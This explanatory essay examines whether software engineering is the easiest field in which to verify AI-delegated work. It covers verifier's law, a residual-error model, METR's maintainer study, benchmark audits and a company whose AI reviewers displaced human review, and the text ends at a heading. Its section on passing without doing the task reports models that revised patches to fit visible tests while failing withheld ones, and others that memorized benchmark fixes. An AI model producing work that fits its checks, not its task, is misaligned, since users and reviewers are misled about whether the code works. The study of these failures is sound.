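# Software engineering as the best case for verifying delegated AI work

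## The argument and what it assumes

People now hand whole pieces of work to AI systems, such as writing a computer program, drafting a legal brief or reading a scan. Verification is the task of establishing that the finished product does what its user needs. It can combine automated checks, which a machine runs without human judgement, with human review, in which a person reads the work or tries it out before accepting it. Many people regard software engineering as the field where delegated AI work is easiest to check, because programmers built low-effort automated checks for one another's work long before AI systems wrote any code. That reputation supports a pessimistic inference, the best-case argument: if people check AI work weakly even in software, they will check it worse in fields that have no such tools.

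### Why code looks easy to check

Programmers write source code in a language such as C or Rust. A compiler translates the code into instructions a processor can carry out, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. The translation is guaranteed to keep the code's meaning, which the security firm Trail of Bits, in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), calls semantic preservation. A line that adds x and y results in an addition, however the compiler rearranges the work for speed. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the language's tools, not the program. This guarantee does not cover the step people now delegate to AI, which is turning a person's request into code.

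A type checker looks for mismatched kinds of data before a program runs, such as a customer's name where a price belongs. Ordinary type checkers catch only basic mistakes like this. *The Specification Spectrum* describes stricter ones that let a programmer define a type such as "positive integer" and then reject any code that might put a zero where that type is required.

A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test for a function that prices parcels might check that a two-kilogram parcel costs $8. Another kind of test runs the code on thousands of random inputs and checks that a general rule always holds, such as that a heavier parcel never costs less than a lighter one. Once somebody has written the tests, rerunning them after every change takes almost no effort.

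When a change is ready, its author opens a pull request, which submits the code for review before it enters the project. The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, along with the results of the automated checks, and can accept the change or ask for corrections. The project's history keeps every earlier state, so a team that accepts a bad change can usually revert it.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and also runs commands and edits files to complete a task. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, treats its own definition as compatible with his in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Because it works in a loop, an agent can write a function, compile it, run the tests, read the error messages, edit the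 function and try again before a person looks at anything. By the time a human reviewer opens the pull request, most of the errors that machines find easily are gone, and the reviewer is left with those that the compiler, the type checker and the tests could not detect.

The argument that code is easy to check rests on checks being automatic and fast, running on every change, and mistakes often being reversible. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) makes the usual case that writing code to solve a problem is hard, but anyone can verify the result by compiling and running it. It qualifies this for larger systems, which it says unit tests (tests of one small part of a program) verify "to an extent".

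How easily software can be verified depends on what one means by verifying. *LLM verification* (2025) sorts tasks by how hard they are to check, and code falls into both the easy and hard groups. It is easy to check whether code passes a specific test, but hard to check whether it fulfils a specification, a statement of what the work must do. The parcel function can correctly return $8 for two kilograms and still charge a negative price for an address abroad, if nobody thought to test one. Some programmers, including Michael Timbs, go further and deny that software is easy to verify at all, arguing that the hard part is deciding what the code should do. A later section discusses that objection.

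### Training on checkable tasks, and checking the results

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei collects examples of tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether it works. From these examples he draws "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the checker can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

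The Instagram example holds for what a visitor can see. A visitor cannot tell in a few minutes whether the site leaks private messages or would fail under ten times the traffic. Wei concedes that, for some data-processing programs, following another person's code and confirming that it works takes as long as writing the program from scratch. He says that once someone has prepared test cases with ample coverage, any submitted solution can be checked quickly, as on Leetcode, a site of programming exercises. The quick check depends on earlier work by whoever wrote the tests.

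Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (November 2025), reached much the same position from the history of automation. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, the best predictor is whether a machine can verify the result, because a network can then practise. To practise, it needs an environment that it can reset, that allows many attempts, and that rewards each attempt automatically. Karpathy says that tasks that meet these conditions, including mathematics and code, progress rapidly, and he expects creative and strategic work to lag. A month later, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he described training against automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage in building language models that year.

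All of this concerns the training claim, which is that AI systems will get good at tasks a machine can score. The checking claim is that people who receive AI work in such a field can and do check it. The word "verifiable" is often used for both, but the training claim can be true where the checking claim is false.

*rethinking verifiability* distinguishes two situations. In the first, the user's own problem can be checked, as when a coding task comes with tests. In the second, the model trains on related problems with known answers, such as competition mathematics, but the user's new problem has no answer key. This gap also exists in programming. A training environment contains tests written for the purpose, whereas a request to add a feature to a ten-year-old billing system may come with no test of the new behaviour. Training against tests may even make the remaining errors harder to find,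 since the model will presumably make most of them in behaviour that tests don't check.

Anthropic's paper of February 2026 addresses the checking claim. The researchers observed that experienced users of Claude Code move from approving each of the agent's steps towards watching it and intervening. They warn in a note that software may be "unusually amenable to supervisory oversight" because people can test, compare and review its outputs before releasing them. They expect this shift to come more slowly, or to take another form, in fields where verifying a result takes the same expertise as producing it. In another note, they list law, medicine and finance as fields where verification may take significant effort. The footnotes describe how people can check software but do not measure how well they do it.

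There are signs of a gap between the two. According to *Karpathy Software 3.0 Talk*, notes on a lecture by the blogger lennxa, Karpathy said that AI systems now generate while people verify, and that verification is the bottleneck. He advised keeping each change small enough to grasp fully and avoiding thousand-line diffs. Karpathy also lists code among the most verifiable tasks. These claims are consistent, because a machine scoring millions of practice attempts is doing a different job, at a very different speed, from a person reading one pull request. An MIT Sloan article on the paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes reviewers who try to read AI output line by line as systems produce more code than any individual can audit. "Often, the code ships anyway," it adds. The article is a journalist's summary, and neither source measures how often this happens, but the best-case argument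 starts from the same suspicion.

### Wentworth's objection

Both claims rest on a more general belief that checking work is easier than doing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that this holds across many domains. For example, if somebody tells him that a program may have a bug, names the line and gives an input that triggers it, confirming the bug is much easier than finding it would have been. He also appeals to computer science, where most theorists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

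John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), rejects the view that verifying solutions is usually easy, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He traces much of their disagreement about AI to this point. If Christiano is right, people can safely delegate even very hard work. Wentworth thinks ordinary shopping is evidence against this view. He expects that research into almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or flip-flops, would reveal a defect that makes his life worse and that would have been worth paying to remove. He did not notice these defects when he bought the things because he did not know what to look for, so the makers had no reason to fix them. He expects delegated AI work to have defects that go unnoticed in the same way.

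In the discussion beneath the post, one commenter applies the point to software. A client who receives a large block of C code from a contractor needs to know whether it does what they want and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to prove both, but the client must first specify what they want in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the code, and then trust the tool's assumptions about attackers. Another commenter suggests that checking can be harder than writing because an author can stick to techniques they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever arrives. An extreme example comes from the theory of computation. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

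A good reply to the extreme example is that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program and can send back anything too tangled to follow. One commenter on Wentworth's post makes a useful distinction between outputs that leave the reviewer unsure and outputs he feels sure of but has misread. The first kind is fairly safe, because he can reject them or ask for an explanation. The second kind is dangerous. The commenter believes a good reviewer seldom meets these, while Wentworth would say they are everywhere. Neither offers a count, and according to the discussion, testing Wentworth's claim would take a lot of resources.

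Leike's example and Wentworth's are also about different tasks. Confirming a bug that someone has pointed out means looking at one line and one input, while confirming that no serious bug remains means considering every line and every input. An AI reviewer, a system that inspects work and reports problems, makes a human reviewer's job more like the easier task, but only for the problems it reports.

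Wentworth's objection does limited damage to the best-case argument. It counts against the idea that checking software is easy, but the argument requires only that checking software is *easier* than checking a legal brief or a diagnosis, which can be true even if all of them are hard to check.

### The premises

None of these writers states the whole inference. Anthropic ranks software above law, medicine and finance for ease of checking, and MIT Sloan reports that human review is falling behind. A comment on Karpathy's essay by the publisher O’Reilly comes closest to the worry about harder fields: people often push AI into uses where verification is difficult. Its example is an AI-written biography of the programmer Tim Bray, with many subtle errors that nobody but Bray would detect. Joined together, the claims make this argument:

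1. Of the fields in which people delegate work to AI, software has the cheapest and most effective checks.
2. Even in software, checking leaves a large share of serious errors in place.
3. In other fields a check costs more, or catches less, or both.
4. People in those fields do not make up for harder checking by checking more.
5. Therefore checking removes a smaller share of serious errors in those fields than it does in software.

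On premise 1, software engineering has at least one rival, formal mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof. Premise 2 is an empirical claim. Premise 3 is plausible for each field taken individually, though "other fields" is a broad category.

The conclusion depends on premise 4, which usually goes unstated, and there are reasons to doubt it. In its own note on law, medicine and finance, Anthropic predicts that the effort of verifying could slow the growth of trust, not that checking will be worse. People would then delegate less, or look harder at what they do delegate. *An Unverifiable World*, a book about fields that have no easy and certain check, describes how people cope. They reserve laborious checks for where those reveal the most, bring in an outside judge, limit the damage any one failure can do, or combine several independent judgements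 so that no single mistake decides the outcome. A hospital or a court that does these things might verify work better than a software team that has excellent tools and trusts them too much. Evidence from those fields is needed to show whether people do take such trouble over AI work.

### Failure where success was most likely

The argument draws its inference from what political scientists call a "crucial case", a single case that can test a theory because of where it stands in relation to the theory. Harry Eckstein wrote about such cases in 1975, and Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, sets out the logic. A most-likely case is one where a theory ought to succeed if it succeeds anywhere, so failure there is very damaging to it. Levy calls this the inverse of the Sinatra inference ("if I cannot make it there, I cannot make it anywhere"). His example is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile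 crisis. A government ought to behave like a single rational actor in a confrontation between superpowers, so evidence that it often had not done so counted more heavily against that model than similar evidence from a routine budget negotiation would have.

Software is the most-likely case for the theory that people generally verify delegated AI work well enough. Testing the theory this way means adjusting degrees of belief, which is how Bennett, another writer on case-study method, describes such research in general. In an invented example, an observer initially gives the theory a 50 per cent chance of being true. He thinks the probability of finding weak review in software is 10 per cent if the theory is true and 60 per cent if it is false. If he finds weak review, his confidence in the theory should fall to about 14 per cent. If he finds good review, it should rise only to about 69 per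 cent, because good review in the easiest field would be unsurprising whether or not the theory was true. Levy stresses this asymmetry.

He adds that a most-likely case has the greatest force when it is also a *least*-likely case for the rival explanation. One rival is that people neglect to verify AI work everywhere. Software is a least-likely case for that because checking is so easy there, so weak review in software would strongly support it. The other rival is that something peculiar to coding produces weak review, perhaps the volume of changes or the ease of undoing them. Software is where that explanation is most likely to hold. If the observer takes it seriously, he might put the probability of weak review in software at 40 per cent even if people verify well in general. The same finding would then lower his confidence that people verify well in general from 50 per cent to 40, rather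 than to 14. Most of the dispute over the best-case argument is about which of these two figures is closer to the truth.

Levy also requires that the theory make fairly precise predictions, that the researcher say in advance which evidence would count against it, and that measurement error be low. The claim "people check weakly" is too vague to meet these conditions, which is one reason to write the argument as arithmetic.

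### Residual error, and when a check pays

Let *p* be the chance that a piece of delegated work contains a serious error. Let the review share *r* be the fraction of pieces that someone checks, and the detection rate *d* the chance that a check catches a serious error that is present. Suppose that the reviewed pieces are a random sample and that people fix every error they catch. Then a faulty piece gets repaired with probability *r·d*, and the residual error, the chance that a piece still contains a serious error after any checking, is

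residual error = *p*(1 − *r·d*).

The product *r·d* is the share of serious errors that checking removes. The argument's conclusion is about this share, and "worse checking" means a lower value of it. If a test suite has already run on everything, *p* can be the error rate among the pieces that passed, and *r* and *d* can describe the human review that follows.

All the figures in this table are invented.

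| Field | *p* | *r* | *d* | Share of errors removed | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Harder field, same review share | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Harder field, more review | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Harder field, more review, more errors | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.165 |

The second row shows the harder field as proponents of the best-case argument would picture it. Checks catch less, people check no more often, and more errors survive. In the third row, people check nine pieces in ten instead of five, and slightly fewer errors survive than in code. The break-even point is a review share of 0.8, where *r·d* is 0.4 in both fields. More checking can compensate only up to a point, because the review share can't exceed 1. If the detection rate in the harder field fell below 0.4, even complete review would remove fewer errors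 than reviewing half the work does in code.

The training claim applies again in the last row. If verifier's law is right, AI systems will be less reliable at tasks that trainers cannot score automatically, so *p* should be higher outside software. More review then improves the checking but still leaves more errors than in code. Fields can therefore rank differently by residual error than by how well people check, and evidence about one ranking does not establish the other.

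Random sampling is the least realistic assumption. Reviewers will do better than the formula predicts if they pick out the risky pieces to check, and worse if they approve the longest and most confusing ones without careful review.

The model so far takes *r* as given, but people choose how much to check, and the choice depends on what a check costs and what it saves. Let *c* be the cost of checking one piece and *L* the loss from an uncaught serious error. A check finds such an error with probability *p·d* and then saves *L*, so it pays when

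*p·d·L* > *c*.

Suppose a small software fix has the values for code above, a loss of $100 if it goes wrong (someone notices, reverts the change and apologises) and a checking cost of $20 in reviewer time. The check saves 0.2 × 0.8 × $100 = $16 on average, so it isn't worth doing. Now suppose a court filing has a detection rate of only 0.5, a loss of $5,000 and a checking cost of $200. This check saves 0.2 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $500 on average, so it is well worth doing, even though it costs ten times as much and catches fewer errors. These figures are also invented, but they show how a sensible developer could skip review in the field where checking is easiest while a sensible lawyer reviews everything in a harder one. Weak review in software would then be due to low stakes, and would be little help in predicting how much review happens in courts.

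That defence of other fields works only if the person who decides whether to check also bears the loss. If $4,000 of the $5,000 loss falls on the client, checking saves the lawyer an expected $100 but takes $200 of work, so the lawyer has a reason to skip it. People also seldom know *p* or *d*. A lawyer who believes that the AI system errs in one filing in a hundred will not check, even when the true figure is one in five.

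Better models also change the calculation by lowering *p*. With the original loss and cost, checking a filing pays only while *p* is above 0.08. At *p* = 0.2, a lawyer who checks every filing leaves a residual error of 0.10. At *p* = 0.05, a check saves $125 on average and costs $200, so the lawyer reasonably stops checking. The residual error is then 0.05, so half as many errors reach the court even though verification has collapsed.

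## Code that passed its tests, judged by the people who maintain the project

Suppose somebody asks a coding agent for a function that splits a restaurant bill evenly. The agent writes this in the language Python, counting in cents:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
    share = total_cents // people
    return [share] * people
```

The function divides the total by the number of people, drops any remainder, and returns a list with that share once for each person. The agent also writes three tests, which check that $9.00 split between three people comes to $3.00 each, $10.00 between four to $2.50 each, and $5.00 for one person to $5.00. All three pass. But $10.00 split between three people comes to $3.33 each, which adds up to $9.99, one cent less than the bill.

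Each check confirmed something true. The compiler confirmed that the text is valid Python. The type checker confirmed that the function takes two whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers, and 333, 333, 333 is such a list. The tests confirmed that three particular bills come out right. None of them could confirm that the shares always add up to the bill, because nobody had written that rule down. A coverage report, which measures how much of the code the tests run, would still show 100 per cent. A test on random bills would find the missing cent almost at once, but only if its author had thought of the rule.

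Fixing the function raises another problem, because who pays the extra cent isn't specified in the request. If a test requires the first person to pay $3.34, a version that charges the last person the extra cent will fail, even though it is just as correct. A maintainer might also reject both versions because the project already has a function for dividing money. These problems also occur with real patches, which are sets of changes to existing code.

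### METR's study of merge decisions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a reported fault that a developer's pull request later fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. An AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch counts as a solution if the tests for the fix now pass and the tests of unrelated behaviour still pass.

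In March 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether maintainers, who decide what enters a project, would accept such patches. It recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one of pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 problems. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or asked for changes and gave a reason.

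The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR treats the rejections as noise in the review process and divides every model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches are accepted 34 per cent of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. Adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

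These two gaps imply that, of every 100 problems, the agents passed the tests on about 58 and the maintainers would have merged the patches for about 23, which the adjustment raises to about 33. Accounts of the study differ because of this adjustment. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted figures. METR's own summary, "roughly half", includes the adjustment for strict maintainers.

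The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally over-strict with both kinds of patch. That could be wrong in either direction, since the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, and standards may have changed since the projects merged them. Disagreement of this size is not unusual. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 62 per cent of the patches.

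METR also converted both measures into a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model succeeds at half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, judged by tests | Time horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old version) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
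| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The benchmark's tasks differ too little in length for precise horizons, and METR stands by only the large difference between the last two columns.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the reported problem. Claude 4 Opus barely raised the merge rate, although many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than Anthropic's models. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the pytest figure may partly reflect that maintainer's standards.

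METR does not claim that the agents cannot write acceptable code. They had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed the code without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, expects progress to close even a tenfold gap quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

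The evidence on the trend is much weaker than the evidence on the gap. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn it reverses. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalyses the merge rates by leaving out one model at a time and predicting it from the others. A flat line predicted better than a rising one (an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129), and the post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five noisy points are too few to support that conclusion, and one of them comes from a different company's model with a particular weakness in code quality. With so little data, a flat line often predicts better simply because it has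 fewer parameters to estimate.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, comes closest to repeating METR's study with newer models. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 projects wrote its 150 tasks and the criteria for a mergeable patch, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Tests and an AI grader apply the criteria, and a patch that fails any essential one scores zero. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 51.8 per cent on the full set and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks. These are average scores rather than merge rates, so they can't be used to measure progress since METR's study. They do suggest that much newer models still fell short of what maintainers wanted, at least on tasks chosen to be hard.

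### Wrong code and unwelcome code

A maintainer may refuse a patch because the code doesn't work or just because they dislike it. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good and bad style come down to the maintainer's opinion. If most refusals were about style, the gap METR found would be weak evidence of errors.

Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. As a check, METR recounted with a pass mark of 80 per cent, which about 85 per cent of the human patches reach. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. Disagreements over finishing touches might therefore account for about a third of the gap. The rest involves patches that maintainers thought needed substantial work, though some of that work could be tidying the code rather than fixing faults.

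Matters of taste are also hard to separate from errors. One FrontierCode task requires a single helper function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes the helper to send warnings elsewhere, most of the message will still go to the old place. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the code. *SWE-Gate* (2026) tests for requirements that reviewers raised in real projects, such as compatibility with existing code, and finds that many repairs pass the functional tests but violate these requirements. Breaking compatibility is hardly a matter of taste, though the original bug report may not have mentioned compatibility.

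Better tests measure correctness more cleanly because style doesn't affect their results. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and used GPT-5 to write stronger tests. They first generated tests from the problem and its known fix, then added more to run relevant lines that the tests had skipped. Next they had the model write subtly wrong versions of the fix, kept those that still passed, and wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8 per cent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

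In one case, which closely resembles the restaurant bill, a fix to Django, a framework for building websites, had to convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Running more lines of code does little to catch errors of this kind. Tests aimed at lines the original tests had skipped exposed wrong patches in only 8 additional problems, while tests built from deliberately wrong fixes exposed them in another 53.

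Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Most of the rest were smaller functional mistakes, such as using the wrong data type. They also found that the new tests for 53 problems depended on details of the known fix, and they revised those tests. Without those problems, 1,683 rejected patches remain. Incorrect code is therefore common among passing patches, whatever share of METR's rejections were matters of taste.

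Sometimes nobody can say whether a patch is correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared 877 passing patches with the developers' own fixes by running both on newly generated inputs, and found that 260 behaved differently. Wu and colleagues report that the researchers then inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The issue reports were often too vague to show which of two behaviours was right. In the same audit, 68 patches failed tests that the projects already had but the benchmark did not run, so an easy check would have caught them.

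A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a change is correct either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI has audited two benchmarks and found many tests with the opposite fault of rejecting correct code. For SWE-bench Verified, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other kinds of faults.

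In one problem, from the tool pylint, the tests import a function named "get_annotation". The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that calls the function anything else fails. In another, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

The 59.4 per cent is a share of only the problems that OpenAI picked because its model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark, and any faults among the other 362 would add to that. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the share of flawed problems lower, at between 5 and 10 per cent. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. These findings are compatible because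 an over-strict test affects a result only when somebody writes a correct patch that it rejects, and many failing patches are wrong. METR's 31 patches were also not a random sample.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

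Some of these tasks instead have misleading instructions, or tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named thin tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. The problem may be larger, because agents' scores fell by 16.5 points on average when Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The results probably differ because the groups started from different evidence. OpenAI's first audit started from failed attempts and its second drew on traces of failures, which tend to expose tests that are too strict, whereas Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed.

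Both audits needed five or six engineers per problem to find out whether a test checks the right thing. Yu and colleagues' method is far cheaper, at about $5 for each problem whose tests it strengthened, but it needs a known correct fix, which someone delegating a new task doesn't have.

### Passing without doing the task

Models sometimes write code that passes the tests but doesn't do what the task requires. Wu and colleagues report an experiment on 449 tasks that used AI-generated tests to select patches and separate tests, withheld from the model, to check them. Among the patches that passed the generated tests, 21.8 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0 per cent of GPT-4o's failed the withheld tests.

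The models then revised their patches using the results of the visible tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed those tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number of these that failed the withheld tests also rose, from 50 to 64. So 22 more patches passed the visible tests, but only 8 more passed both sets. GPT-4o also gained 22 passes on the visible tests, and 9 more of its patches passed both sets. The experiment measures overfitting, in which work fits the checks it faces better than it fits the task. It doesn't show that either model meant to deceive anyone, but the user is left with a wrong patch either way.

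Memorization can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. All the leading models it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes, which they must have seen in training. Passing a test through memorization is weak evidence of how a model would handle a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

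### How many wrong patches the tests catch

Yu and colleagues' counts give a rough estimate of the detection rate *d* for SWE-bench Verified's tests. Thirty agents each attempted 500 problems, making 15,000 attempts. The original tests passed 11,041 and rejected 3,959, and the stronger tests rejected another 2,184. If every rejection was right and no wrong patches remained, the original tests caught 3,959 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or 64 per cent.

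Neither assumption is quite true. Leaving out the stronger tests' rejections on the 53 doubtful problems raises the estimated detection rate to about 70 per cent. If a fifth of the original rejections were of correct patches, which is conceivable given OpenAI's audit, the rate drops to about 59 per cent. Wrong patches that even the stronger tests missed would lower it further. A reasonable estimate is 60 to 70 per cent, which means that tests alone let through about a third of the wrong patches.

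That figure probably makes the tests available in ordinary work look better than they are, because a new feature, unlike a benchmark problem, may come with no tests of its own. The user then has only the project's older tests and whatever tests the agent writes for itself. A project with a nearly complete specification is better placed. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured how well AI-written tests separate good patches from bad. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the known fix in 59 per cent of tasks. In only 9 per cent of tasks did they also accept every correct patch in the sample and reject every incorrect one. Agents' tests can be worse in practice. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 28 of the accepted speed improvements came with tests, but for 17 of them the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the change worked.

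About one in five of the patches that passed the tests in Yu and colleagues' data were wrong. Users notice this share, which depends on the agent as well as the tests. The agents got about 41 per cent of attempts wrong, and the tests caught 64 per cent of the wrong patches. If an agent got only 10 per cent wrong and the tests caught the same proportion, about 4 per cent of its passing patches would be wrong. This assumes that a better agent's mistakes are as easy to detect as a worse one's, which may not hold if the agent improved by training against tests.

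These results support the best-case argument's premise that checking in software leaves many serious errors in place, but only where people rely on tests alone. The maintainers in METR's study found further faults in patches that had already passed, so human review raises the detection rate. Because METR paid them to read every patch it sent, the study measures what review can find but doesn't show how often developers with their own deadlines review patches.

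## A company that doubled its code output, and the AI reviewers that took over

Company records give a better idea of what happens when review competes with a developer's other work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. It gave its records to outside researchers but took no part in the analysis. Their paper, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

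Developers adopted the tools at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption. They then subtracted the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone at once, such as a holiday or pressure from the target, but not the effect of a change in someone's working habits that began in the same month as their AI use.

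Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for the whole rise. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting the tools and continuing to use them multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and two stricter methods give smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Whatever the cause of the rise, reviewers had more and longer changes to read.

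### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per human reviewer doubled. AI reviewers did much of the additional reviewing.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
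| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. If the first column describes those early months, human reviewers commented on about 39 of the 100 and later on about 65 of the 310, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

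The median reviewer went on writing comments in about three reviews a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers read the extra changes less closely than the old ones. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found no problems, but if reviewers had been as careful as before, their commented reviews should have increased too, unless the code had become much better.

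Reviewers' trust or distrust of AI code does not seem to explain the fall in human review. The company labels pull requests it attributes to AI, and by the end about 90 per cent were labelled. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, controlling for size, labelled ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to the merge. Reviewers apparently gave AI code slightly more attention when they reviewed it, but they reviewed a smaller share of both labelled and unlabelled changes.

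Before output rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered anyway, because a smaller share of changes went through written human review. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

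### Whether more errors got through

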